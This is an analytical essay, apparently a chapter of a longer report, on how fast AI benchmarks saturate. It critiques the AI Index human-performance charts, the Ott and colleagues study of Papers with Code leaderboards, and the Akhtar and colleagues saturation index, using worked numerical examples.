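Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, cite the *International AI Safety Report* among their evidence that benchmarks have become increasingly saturated, and ask what a saturated score implies about a model. They ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 variations such as paraphrases and formatting changes, and counted the examples on which a model gave the same answer every time. Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that a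 model sorts by sentiment, every model scored between 95% and 97% and gave fully consistent answers on 81% to 94% of the examples. High scores on an old test thus indicate fairly stable behaviour on that test. But the experiment covers only mild rewordings and models with openly available weights, so it is weak evidence that a line above zero on the chart shows mastery of the ability the line is named after.

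## What do the AI Index charts measure, and can intervals be read from them?

The Our World in Data series ends in 2023, but Stanford HAI redraws a similar chart every year for the AI Index. It is called "Select AI Index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance" and appears in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. In a footnote to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), the AI Index team explains the scale. For each year, the team takes the best model's score X on a benchmark and divides it by the human baseline:

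plotted value = 100% × X / Human

A line therefore reaches 100% when a model does as well as people. If the best system solves 6.9% of the problems in MATH and the human baseline is 90%, the plotted value is 6.9/90, or about 8%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best systems are now 7.9 percentage points ahead of people on MATH. With the same baseline, that is a score of 97.9% and a plotted value of about 109%.

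A plotted value of 105% means the model's score is 5% higher than the human score, a difference that is usually less than 5 percentage points. On VQA, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, the best model of 2022 scored 84.3% and people score about 80%, according to Stanford HAI. The plotted value is therefore 105%, while the gap is about 4.3 points.

### The same data on two scales

The Dynabench scale measures how much of the original gap between machine and human remains, while the AI Index scale doesn't account for that gap. Two hypothetical tests show the difference. Test A asks for short written answers, and test B asks yes-or-no questions.

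| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 80% | 80% |
| First system | 8% | 60% |
| Later system | 76% | 76% |
| AI Index scale, first system | 10% | 75% |
| AI Index scale, later system | 95% | 95% |
| Dynabench scale, first system | −1 | −1 |
| Dynabench scale, later system | −0.06 | −0.20 |

The later system on test A has closed 94% of the original gap and the one on test B only 80%, yet the two look equally good on the AI Index scale. The scale also does not adjust for guessing, so a program that answered test B at random would appear at 63% of human level.

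The Dynabench scale hides how far each system had to climb, because both lines start at −1.

Both scales give the same date for a human-level crossing, because X/Human reaches 100% exactly when X − Human reaches zero. The AI Index scale, unlike the other, doesn't need a first score, so a missing early result doesn't move the other points. But it is less informative near the top. If people get 95% of answers right and a system improves from 95% to 98%, its line rises by only about three points while its errors fall by more than half.

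### The 2023 review of yearly gains

A year before the 2024 chart, the AI Index team used yearly gains to examine saturation. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023) analysed roughly 50 benchmarks and charted 23 of them, with one bar for the improvement since launch and another for the improvement in the last year. The median improvement was 42.4% since launch and 4% in the last year, and all but seven benchmarks gained less than 5% in that year.

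These are relative changes. ImageNet's score rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022 and by 27.7 points over the decade to 2022, a relative gain of 44% for the decade. Small gains are partly due to this measure, because even a perfect score would have been only 10% higher than ImageNet's 91%.

The figure can't support Stanford HAI's additional claim that benchmarks were reaching saturation increasingly fast. It shows that many curves had gone flat by 2022, but a curve that took ten years to flatten can have the same small bar for the last year as one that took two. The review doesn't give the durations needed to compare older and newer benchmarks.

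A flat year is also a poor end date for an interval, because scores can rise again. ImageNet barely improved in 2022 but gained 1.54% in 2023, according to the next edition from Stanford HAI. A curve can also flatten because researchers lose interest, one of the causes Ott and colleagues listed. That may have happened with SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, which the Stanford team left out of the 2023 edition because nobody had posted a new record on either.

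### Which benchmarks entered and left

Both versions of SQuAD were back a year later as lines on the human-performance chart. The table follows the chart from there.

| Edition | Lines | Entered | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, VQA, VCR, SuperGLUE, aNLI, MMLU, MATH | – |
| 2025 | 8 | GPQA Diamond, MMMU | SQuAD 1.1, VCR, aNLI |
| 2026 | 11 | OSWorld, AIME, SWE-bench Verified | none |

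VCR tests commonsense reasoning about pictures. aNLI, which is a different benchmark from Dynabench's ANLI, tests reasoning about the most likely explanation for some observations. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions, and MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and other images. The three newest lines cover tasks on a real computer (OSWorld), a mathematics competition (AIME) and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

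The 2025 chart dropped the lines for SQuAD 1.1, aNLI and VCR. Models had already beaten people on the first two, but as of 2023 Stanford HAI still named VCR as one of the few tasks on which AI trailed people. The VCR paper dates from November 2018, so its line had run for five years without reaching 100%, longer than any of the finished lines that began after ImageNet. Whether or not models caught up in 2024, the 2025 chart doesn't show how long VCR lasted.

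The benchmarks covered elsewhere in the chapter changed faster than those on the human-performance chart. The 2024 edition lists 15 benchmarks that the team had stopped tracking. Their median introduction year was 2017, and the team recorded an improvement in the last year for only three. The edition also lists 18 new benchmarks, 13 from 2023 and five from 2021. ImageNet, SuperGLUE, VQA and aNLI were all dropped, but the team kept them on the human-performance chart, where a beaten benchmark is still useful as a sign of past progress.

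### The intervals the chart permits

None of the four editions includes a table of intervals in its discussion of saturation. The list of dropped benchmarks comes closest, since it gives the year each one appeared, but not when any of them reached human level or a ceiling.

The chapters' text gives several crossing years, so some intervals can still be worked out. As with Our World in Data's dates, the true interval can be up to a year shorter or longer than the difference between the labelled years. For a line that hadn't reached 100%, the table gives the shortest possible interval.

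| Benchmark | Released | Passed human baseline | Possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 5 to 7 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2017 | less than 2 years |
| VQA | 2017 | 2020 | 2 to 4 years |
| VCR | 2018 | not by 2023 | at least 5 years |
| aNLI | 2019 | 2021 | 1 to 3 years |
| MATH | 2021 | 2024 | 2 to 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 2024 | less than 2 years |
| MMMU, baseline of 82.6% | 2023 | 2025 | 1 to 3 years |
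| MMMU, baseline of 88.6% | 2023 | not by 2025 | at least 2 years |
| OSWorld | 2024 | not by 2025 | at least 1 year |

The lines for SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU have also passed 100%, but the discussion of the chart doesn't give the years, so the reader has to estimate them from the curves. AIME has no single release date because the organisers set new problems for each contest.

Among the benchmarks in the table where models reached the baseline, only ImageNet clearly took longer than the rest. For the later ones, the differences between year labels are 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1, plus 2 for MMMU on the lower baseline. SQuAD 1.1 and GPQA Diamond came out seven years apart, and models reached the baseline equally quickly on both, as far as whole years can show. This is too little data to rule out a trend, but it doesn't look like a drop from many years to a few months. The AI Index chart doesn't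 include MNIST or Switchboard, so it lacks the decades-long intervals in the Dynabench chart.

The chart shows at most half of the longest interval here, ImageNet's six years, because the time axis begins in 2012, three years after ImageNet came out. Someone who measured ImageNet's line from its left end to 100% would get three years, the same as for VQA.

Short intervals calculated from year labels depend heavily on when in the year the events fall. The GPQA paper dates from November 2023, and the first model to beat its expert baseline of 81.2% was OpenAI's o3, with 87.7%. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, about 13 months after the paper. If it had waited two more weeks, the year labels would have differed by two years instead of one. For SQuAD 1.1, Stanford HAI dates the crossing to 2017 and Voronoi to 2018, which changes the difference from one year to two.

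MMMU has two rows because its human baseline changed between editions. Stanford HAI's 2025 edition compared o1's 78.2% with a human score of 82.6%, while its *Technical Performance* (2026) uses the best human expert's score, 88.6%. The same o1 score is 95% of the first baseline but 88% of the second. Whether models have reached human level also depends on which baseline is used. GPT-5.1 passed the lower one in November 2025 with 83.2%, but the best model in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was still 0.4 points short of the higher one.

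### From "a few years" to "months"

The AI Index team's statements about speed grew stronger over these editions, though not steadily. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the co-directors wrote that AI progress in general had accelerated in 2023. Nestor Maslej, the report's editor-in-chief, was more specific. He told *Nature*, as relayed by the technology site NoypiGeeks, that benchmarks used to serve researchers for five to ten years but now often become obsolete in just a few. ImageNet fits the older pattern, and most of the later lines on the charts fit the newer one.

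In 2025, the chapter's first highlight was that AI "masters new benchmarks faster than ever". Stanford HAI supported this with gains on three 2023 benchmarks. Within a year, the best score rose by 18.8 percentage points on MMMU, by 48.9 on GPQA and from 4.4% to 71.7% on SWE-bench. These gains are large, but the highlight includes no first-year gains for older benchmarks to compare them with. "Masters" also doesn't fit MMMU, where the best model still scored 4.4 points below people. Later in the chapter, Stanford HAI wrote that even new and harder tests often stay relevant for only a few years.

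The claim that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months" appeared in 2026 alongside a figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The best score on that test rose by 30 percentage points in a year, to 38.3%. That is too low to count as saturation under any of the usual definitions, so the figure shows rapid progress rather than saturation within months.

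Other results in the 2026 chapter come closer:

- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, appeared in 2025, and the best system reached 84.6% by February 2026. That crosses an 80% threshold within 14 months at most. But the top 15 systems ranged from 38.5% to 84.6%, so the test still separated them easily.
- On Cybench, 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks, the best score went from 15% in 2024 to 93% by early 2026. The paper dates from August 2024, so models crossed 90% in well under two years.
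- On MathArena, scores rose from about 83% to 97% between November and December 2025. MathArena continually takes in problems from new contests, however, so it isn't a fixed set of items with a single release date.

Stanford HAI considers a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates models, and the best candidate is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU released in June 2024. In early 2026, the scores of its top 15 models spanned just over four points. The benchmark has more than 12,000 questions, so even a 0.8-point gap between two scores near 90% is unlikely to be due to chance, and the first and third models were 1.9 points apart. But rewording the prompt can shift a score by about 2%, enough to account for the 1.9-point gap. If MMLU-Pro counts as saturated, it took at most about 20 months from release.

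Other benchmarks in the same chapter have lasted longer. WebArena, which tests systems on tasks on realistic websites, dates from July 2023. By early 2026, the best system completed 74.3% of its tasks and people completed 78.2%, so no system had reached human level after two and a half years. The chapter's figures support lifetimes of one to two years for the benchmarks that saturated fastest, and longer ones for others.

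In its 2026 discussion of the chart, Stanford HAI also claims that the pace of improvement on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld is "rapidly accelerating". As evidence, it says that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. But in the chapter's figure for that benchmark, the best model solved 76.8% of the problems in February 2026. The two numbers could agree if "close to 100%" means a percentage of the human baseline, as on the chart, and that baseline is a little under 80%. Stanford HAI doesn't give the baseline in either place, and readers could easily conclude that models had solved nearly every problem.

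### Why the newer lines look faster

A line on this chart can be steep because models reached human level quickly or because they started far below it. Suppose models start 90 points below human level on test A and 25 points below it on test B, and reach it on both after two years. The line for A would be more than three times as steep, although both tests lasted equally long. The Dynabench scale doesn't have this problem because every line starts at −1 and reaches human level at 0.

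Benchmark designers now write tests that current models mostly fail, so the lines for new benchmarks start low on the chart. On OSWorld, scores rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% against a human baseline of 72.35%, so its line rises from 17% to 92% of human level. On MMMU, the best score rose from 59.4% to 78.2% between 2023 and 2024, so its line rises from 72% to 95% when measured against the lower human baseline. OSWorld's line climbs more than three times as far, although both end just short of human level. Each time the AI Index team adds a hard new test, the right-hand side of the chart gets another steep line, whether or not benchmark lifetimes are changing.

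The newer lines also haven't had time to show long intervals. A benchmark from 2023 that models beat by the end of 2025 took at most three years, while one from 2009 could have taken up to 17. The slow benchmarks from 2023 are still below 100%, so a comparison of only the lines that have reached 100% includes all the old benchmarks but only the fastest new ones.

The AI Index team chooses one benchmark for each task and doesn't publish a rule for the choice. In 2025, it said it had added GPQA Diamond and MMMU "to showcase the progress of AI systems" on extremely challenging tasks. That is a reasonable aim for an annual report, but it favours benchmarks that show progress. The 2026 chapter includes at least four other benchmarks with human baselines that the team could have plotted. The best scores are 95% of the human baseline on WebArena, 89% on Video-MMMU (questions about educational videos),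 81% on GAIA (questions for a general-purpose assistant) and 56% on ClockBench (reading analogue clocks). Stanford HAI names only two of the 11 plotted lines as still below human level. Adding these four would have made it at least six of 15.

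## What did the analyses of Papers with Code find?

A small team chooses the benchmarks in the AI Index charts. Papers with Code had a much broader collection. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) describes the site as a kind of Wikipedia of machine learning that linked papers to their code and organised benchmark results by task, dataset and metric. Each combination, such as image classification on ImageNet by top-1 accuracy, had a leaderboard showing the best score so far.

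Ott and colleagues downloaded the site's full data as of 30 July 2022 and kept two very active fields, computer vision and natural language processing (NLP). This gave them 3,765 benchmarks in 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates, so a curve of scores over time would have at most two points for the rest.

These counts describe the database at a single moment, so they can't show a change over time, though Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce them as evidence that the number of benchmarks suitable for repeated reporting drops over time. A benchmark with results from only two dates may have appeared in 2014 and found few users, or it may have appeared a few months before the download. The 51% figure shows only how thin the records are.

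### From leaderboards to three shapes

Ott and colleagues first inverted the metrics for which lower is better, such as error rates, so that higher was better for every metric. This took some manual work because Papers with Code listed 87 metrics as higher-is-better for one benchmark and lower-is-better for another. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the cleaned-up database, which has 1,995 entries for performance metrics.

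For each benchmark and metric, the team extracted the SOTA curve, the series of results that each set a new record. They grouped the curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least one year. Most benchmarks had no curve that met these criteria.

| Benchmarks with | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| at least one result | 3,765 | 100% |
| results at three or more dates | 1,935 | 51% |
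| a curve long enough to group by shape | 654 | 17% |

The 654 benchmarks supplied 1,079 curves, since a benchmark with two metrics can have two curves. The team sorted the curves with a self-organising map, a simple type of neural network that starts with a few random template curves. At each step, the program takes a real curve and moves the closest template slightly towards it. After 50,000 steps, the templates have settled into typical shapes, and the program groups each real curve with the template it most resembles. The user sets the number of templates in advance, so the number of groups is largely a choice.

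| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early flattening | 378 | 35% |
| Standstill followed by a jump | 241 | 22% |

In the early-flattening group, scores soon come close to the best result on record and then rise very little. The team also searched for the real curves most similar to three ideal ones. They used a straight line for steady growth and the function −1/*x*, with *x* from 1 to 50, for early flattening. That function completes 82% of its rise in the first 8% of its length. They used its mirror image for a late jump, with 82% of the rise in the last 8%.

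Before comparing real curves with the ideal ones, Ott and colleagues rescaled each curve's scores to run from 0 to 1 and resampled all curves to the same length. The self-organising map also needs inputs of equal length, so the three groups presumably rest on similar preparation. Resampling removes the information needed to tell how long a benchmark took to level off. A benchmark that levels off four months into a one-year record has the same shape as one that levels off four years into a twelve-year record, so "early" means early relative to the rest of the curve.

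The one-year minimum also limits the groups' value as evidence about benchmark lifetimes, because it excludes the benchmarks that would support the claim of saturation within months. If the last record on a benchmark came eight months after the first, for example, its curve is too short for the analysis.

The shapes also don't correspond to any of the three meanings of saturation. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, but systems had passed its human baseline by 2015, and Stanford HAI used it as its example of saturation. All three descriptions are reasonable because they refer to different features of the same curve.

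### The formula for relative improvement

To compare progress across benchmarks, the team needed a floor and a ceiling for each one. Ideally, they wrote, a trivially simple program would set the floor and careful human experts the ceiling, but such data don't exist for the vast majority of benchmarks. They used each benchmark's own results instead. If A is the first result, M is the last and best one, and R_i is the *i*-th record, the relative improvement is

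r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A), for *i* > 1

Suppose a benchmark has four records, 55, 60, 64 and 66, for a total rise of 11 points. The first improvement is 5 points, so it counts as 5/11, or 0.45. The next two, of 4 and 2 points, count as 0.36 and 0.18. The table compares this benchmark with two others.

| Hypothetical benchmark | Records | Relative improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled at 66 | 55, 60, 64, 66 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 |
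| Solved | 89, 94, 98, 100 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 |
| Stalled at 66, then a breakthrough | 55, 60, 64, 66, 88 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.06, 0.67 |

The improvements on each benchmark add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the last result always counts as 100%. A benchmark on which systems are stuck at 66% therefore looks the same as one on which they answer everything correctly. A later result also changes all the earlier values, as the third row shows. The step from 55 to 60 was nearly half of all progress on the benchmark before the breakthrough and is less than a sixth after it.

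The size of a typical improvement also depends on how many records a benchmark has. With *k* records, the average is 1/(*k* − 1), which is 0.5 for three records and 0.1 for eleven. Newer benchmarks have had less time to accumulate records, so their average improvement tends to be larger on this scale, whatever their systems can do. This could help explain why Ott and colleagues found modest improvements in NLP until 2018 and a slight cluster of large ones around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language systems improved sharply while the benchmarks were not yet saturated, which may also be right.

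The study has no human baseline and doesn't calculate how long any benchmark took to go from release to saturation. The team published the dated records, so others could use them to find when a benchmark passed a chosen score. Anyone doing this would have to look up the benchmark's release date elsewhere, because each curve starts with the first result on Papers with Code.

### The life of a benchmark, year by year

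Ott and colleagues also drew a life-cycle map, which puts each benchmark into one of four classes for every year:

- new, if it has its first result that year;
- active, if it is an established benchmark with at least one new record;
- idle, if it has no results that year, or has results but no new record;
- abandoned, if it has no results from that year onwards.

In NLP, researchers introduced only a few benchmarks before 2015 and many between 2015 and 2019. They added fewer in 2020, mostly for inference and reasoning. From 2019 on, many NLP benchmarks across different tasks had no new records. In computer vision, researchers kept setting records well into 2021 on some of the oldest tasks, including image classification and semantic segmentation, in which a system labels the regions of a picture.

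The idle class combines benchmarks on which teams tried and failed to set a record with benchmarks that nobody was using any more.

The map may class recent benchmarks as abandoned when they are only idle. It shows a benchmark with no results in 2015 but a new one in 2017 as idle in 2015, but it shows one with no results in early 2022 as abandoned, because the data end before anyone could have returned to it. The number of abandoned benchmarks is highest in 2021, which Ott and colleagues attribute partly to the cut-off date.

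### Was early flattening becoming more common?

In their discussion, Ott and colleagues write that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly trends towards stagnation or saturation, and that this was "especially marked in the recent past". This is the closest the study comes to claiming that benchmarks are lasting for less and less time. The team doesn't test that claim directly in the published results or compare the shapes of older and newer curves. Such a comparison is possible, since the supplementary data list each benchmark's group.

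An earlier version of the paper by Ott and colleagues, based on 1,688 benchmarks and data to June 2021, reported that a growing share of active benchmarks had no new records. It also reported that in 2020, NLP benchmarks without new records outnumbered those with them for the first time. The published version omits both findings and mentions only the large number of benchmarks without new records from 2019 on.

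Even the earlier findings would not show that benchmark lifetimes had become shorter, because idle benchmarks accumulate even when lifetimes stay the same. Suppose researchers publish 100 benchmarks a year from 2013, and each one sees new records for exactly three calendar years and then goes idle. In 2015, all 300 benchmarks are new or active. By 2018, 300 of the 600 benchmarks are idle, and by 2019, 400 of the 700 are.

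In the earlier version, 101 of 292 curves (35%) flattened early. The share was also 35% in the published version, which has an extra year of data and more than twice as many benchmarks. If early flattening had become much more common among the newest benchmarks, one might expect the share to have risen. This is weak evidence, because the versions differ in more than the extra year and a benchmark needed five entries before its curve counted, but it doesn't support the sentence about the recent past.

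### What one third of the records can show

Papers with Code never included all published results. To estimate how many it lacked, Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers, and 14 of these, or 3.84%, reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would have reported records. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, about a third of that estimate.

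The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 14 papers. The team chose the sample size for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.84% estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 365 runs from about 2.3% to 6.3%, which puts the coverage between a fifth and just over half. The description of the method also suggests that the readers may have counted only records that Papers with Code lacked. In that case, the total would be 291 plus 95, and the coverage would be about a quarter.

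Some of the curves had few points to begin with. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), another analysis of the site's data, used 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, with an average of fewer than four per benchmark and a maximum of 13. This was too little data to establish whether improvements shrink exponentially or according to a power law.

Missing results can shift a benchmark's dates by months. Suppose a benchmark gets a new record score every four months, and each has a one-in-three chance of appearing in the database. On average, the database will miss two of these scores before it includes one, so its first result above the human baseline will come about eight months after the actual first. Its first result of any kind will be late by a similar amount.

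This affects the interval differently depending on the starting point. The next table uses a hypothetical benchmark with seven records, set 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 months after publication. A system first reaches human level in month 16. The last three rows assume that the database has only two of the seven records.

| Records in the database | Interval from first recorded result | Interval from publication |
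|---|---|---|
| All seven | 16 months | 16 months |
| Months 8 and 16 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Months 4 and 20 | 16 months | 20 months |
| Months 0 and 24 | 24 months | 24 months |

Missing records can make a benchmark appear to cross the human baseline later than it did, but never earlier. An interval measured from publication can therefore only be too long, while one measured from the first recorded result can also be too short. If the crossing is recent, or if researchers drop the benchmark soon after it, the database may not record the crossing. When only two results reach the human baseline, the chance that both are missing is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%.

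Missing records could make some very short intervals look longer, since a delay of eight months would double an interval of eight months. They could also exaggerate any trend towards shorter intervals if older benchmarks lack more of their records, because the older benchmarks' intervals from publication would be overstated by more. Ott and colleagues cite *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of dataset use between 2015 and 2020, for the finding that Papers with Code is somewhat biased towards recent work. The same study found that the papers missing from the site mostly have few citations. If the records that matter most are usually present, the real delays are smaller than in the model.

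Missing results change the shape of a curve as well as its dates. A recorded score stays flat until the next recorded result, so a curve without its intermediate results can look like a standstill followed by a jump. Some of the 241 curves in that group may reflect ordinary growth with missing data.

### Who sets the records, and when

The model's regular four-month spacing is also unrealistic, because records depend on which researchers take part and how they respond to one another. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, using 25 popular benchmarks from Papers with Code. These had about 2,000 results, or around 80 each, so their curves are far more complete than most in the larger study.

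The team linked the results to the people and institutions behind them, and grouped these into communities that extended beyond co-authorship. Communities were more likely to raise the state of the art if they included several institutions, with both universities and companies among them, and kept working on a benchmark. When one did, the new record became a "watershed" for many other participants.

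A benchmark that attracts a persistent, well-connected group of researchers soon after release may reach human level years before an equally difficult one that doesn't. The time from release to saturation therefore measures attention as well as difficulty. If a record changes what other teams do next, records will probably come in bursts, with quiet periods between them. A year without a new record therefore doesn't show that progress on a benchmark has ended.

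The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, gives another reason to interpret short intervals carefully. Very quick progress may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that researchers have tuned their systems to the benchmark without making them equally good at the problem it is meant to test.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also argue that results below the state of the art reflect an important part of the activity on a benchmark. These results could help split the idle class in the life-cycle map by showing whether anyone was still trying to beat the record.

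The team warns that its results can't be extrapolated beyond the selected benchmarks. In the data of Ott and colleagues, the most popular 10% of NLP datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. Famous benchmarks such as GLUE and ImageNet belong to this minority, so their lifetimes are a poor guide to those of the rest, most of which never had enough users for anyone to observe saturation.

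### The end of Papers with Code

Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. That date comes from CodeSOTA, which runs its own leaderboards and has an interest in presenting the old ones as dead, but the online-course company Coursera gives the same date. The old leaderboards are gone, and the site's address now redirects to Trending Papers, a feed of popular papers and their code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

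The data survive in Hugging Face's frozen *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds about 300,000 links between papers and code and about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. Ott and colleagues counted 3,765 benchmarks in two fields alone, so if the archive is complete, a row must often cover more than one benchmark. Their cleaned-up copy of the data is also public, but it ends in July 2022. Researchers can still use these files to calculate intervals for older benchmarks. For a benchmark that systems had not yet beaten when the site closed, they can calculate only a minimum interval, and newer benchmarks are missing.

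Several projects have tried to fill the gap, but none has yet replaced the full collection. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote that he was rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and generate leaderboards, and that he checked the results himself. So far he had included only high-impact papers that he knew to be state of the art. This works for showing which system leads today, but it leaves out the early, weaker results needed to plot the start of a progress curve.

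Papers with Code closed at a bad time for research on benchmark lifetimes, because seven months later Akhtar and colleagues called for studies with continuous-time leaderboard data, which could distinguish saturation from temporary plateaus.

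## What did the systematic studies of 2025 and 2026 measure?

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues recorded the five best scores on each of 60 benchmarks at a single point in time and measured how far apart those scores were. They expressed loss of separation as a formula, which Ott and colleagues had not attempted. They called for continuous-time leaderboard data because they had none.

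### How the team chose 60 benchmarks

The team read 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It found 190 different benchmarks in them, and a search of highly cited papers added only two more. The team kept benchmarks that were text-only and had public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The team then added scarce types of benchmark, such as multilingual ones, to allow comparisons between groups.

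The five-report rule favours benchmarks that companies kept using. A test that models saturated within a few months might never reach five reports, so the sample may lack some of the shortest-lived benchmarks. It may also lack many of the oldest, because it excludes any that developers abandoned before 2022.

The 60 benchmarks were between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each, including its release date, the number of items, who wrote the items and whether the answers are public.

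Akhtar and colleagues also had a practical reason for dropping human baselines. Many benchmarks have no human score, and researchers have measured the existing scores inconsistently. Dropping the baselines let the team treat HumanEval and GSM8K, which caused trouble for the Contextual AI chart, like any other benchmark. But the result doesn't show how well models do the task compared with people.

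### The saturation index, step by step

The index uses the number of test items *n*, the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, with scores written as fractions. The calculation has four steps.

1. Effective sample size: *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5
2. Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(*s*₁(1−*s*₁) + *s*₅(1−*s*₅)) / *n*ₑ]
3. Gap relative to its error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
4. Saturation index: *S* = exp(−*R*²)

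If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows, *S* falls towards 0. The team sorts the values into five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. It treats the top two categories as saturated.

Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a benchmark of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 0.90. The effective sample size is 100, the standard error is about 0.040, and *R* is 0.02/0.040, or about 0.49. The index is exp(−0.24), or 0.78, so the benchmark is in the high category.

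The first step is the unusual one, because the standard formula uses *n* itself. The team's benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n*, it argues, the largest ones would get artificially low values. But the choice of exponent decides the outcome in the example:

| Exponent of *n* | Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
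| 0 | 1 | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 points | 4.9 | practically 0 |

There is a case for some reduction, because the standard formula accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, and adding questions doesn't remove that effect. But this argument doesn't support an exponent of one half in particular.

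Whether the boundary for "high" is stricter or looser than an ordinary significance test also depends on the size of the benchmark. An *S* of 0.7 corresponds to an *R* of about 0.6. On 10,000 items, that is a gap of six ordinary standard errors, though about two are enough to call a difference significant. On any benchmark with more than about 120 items, the index can label the top models inseparable even though an ordinary test would separate the first from the fifth.

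This happens in one of the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through. The last two columns below are recalculated from their figures, using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | *S*, as published | *S*, full sample size | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
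| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, is a clear case of saturation. The top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and no reasonable statistical test would separate them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the fifth-ranked model trails by almost three ordinary standard errors. The benchmark counts as saturated even though this is a real difference by the usual standard.

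LiveBench, a regularly updated mixture of tasks, has the highest index of the five, but the top models score only about 79%. That makes it a case of stagnation, as the team itself suggests. The formula can't distinguish stagnation from saturation because it has no term for the ceiling. The team uses the best observed score as a stand-in, which puts the best model at the ceiling on every benchmark, however hard.

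In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of how stagnation can end after an architectural breakthrough. So the date when the index passed 0.7 would not always be a final end date.

### How much the settings matter

The team tested the index by changing its settings one at a time and comparing the results with the original ones.

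| Change | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| Third-best model instead of fifth-best | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the ordering of the benchmarks is stable, and the correlations support this. But the number of saturated benchmarks depends on the categories, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category when the full sample size is used. The two columns are consistent because an exponent of 1 lowers every value of *S*, which can preserve the order while moving most benchmarks into a lower category.

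The team adds that most moves are to a neighbouring category. But when the exponent is 1, all five of its own cases change category, and three move by more than one. MATH-500, for example, goes from very high to low. Of the three cases that had counted as saturated, only LiveBench still does, by a narrow margin.

The number of models compared affects *S* because the fifth-best may be an old one. For example, the top five models on an invented 400-question benchmark might score 96%, 96%, 95%, 91% and 84%. *S* is then a low 0.19 when measured from first to fifth but 0.98 when measured from first to third, although the top three are just as hard to tell apart in both calculations.

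### Twenty-nine of sixty

With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The mean index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest.

In their abstract, Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation rates increase with age, but in the results they call the trend modest and not statistically significant. If each of the three groups had about 20 benchmarks, the difference of 11.6 percentage points would have a standard error of around 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

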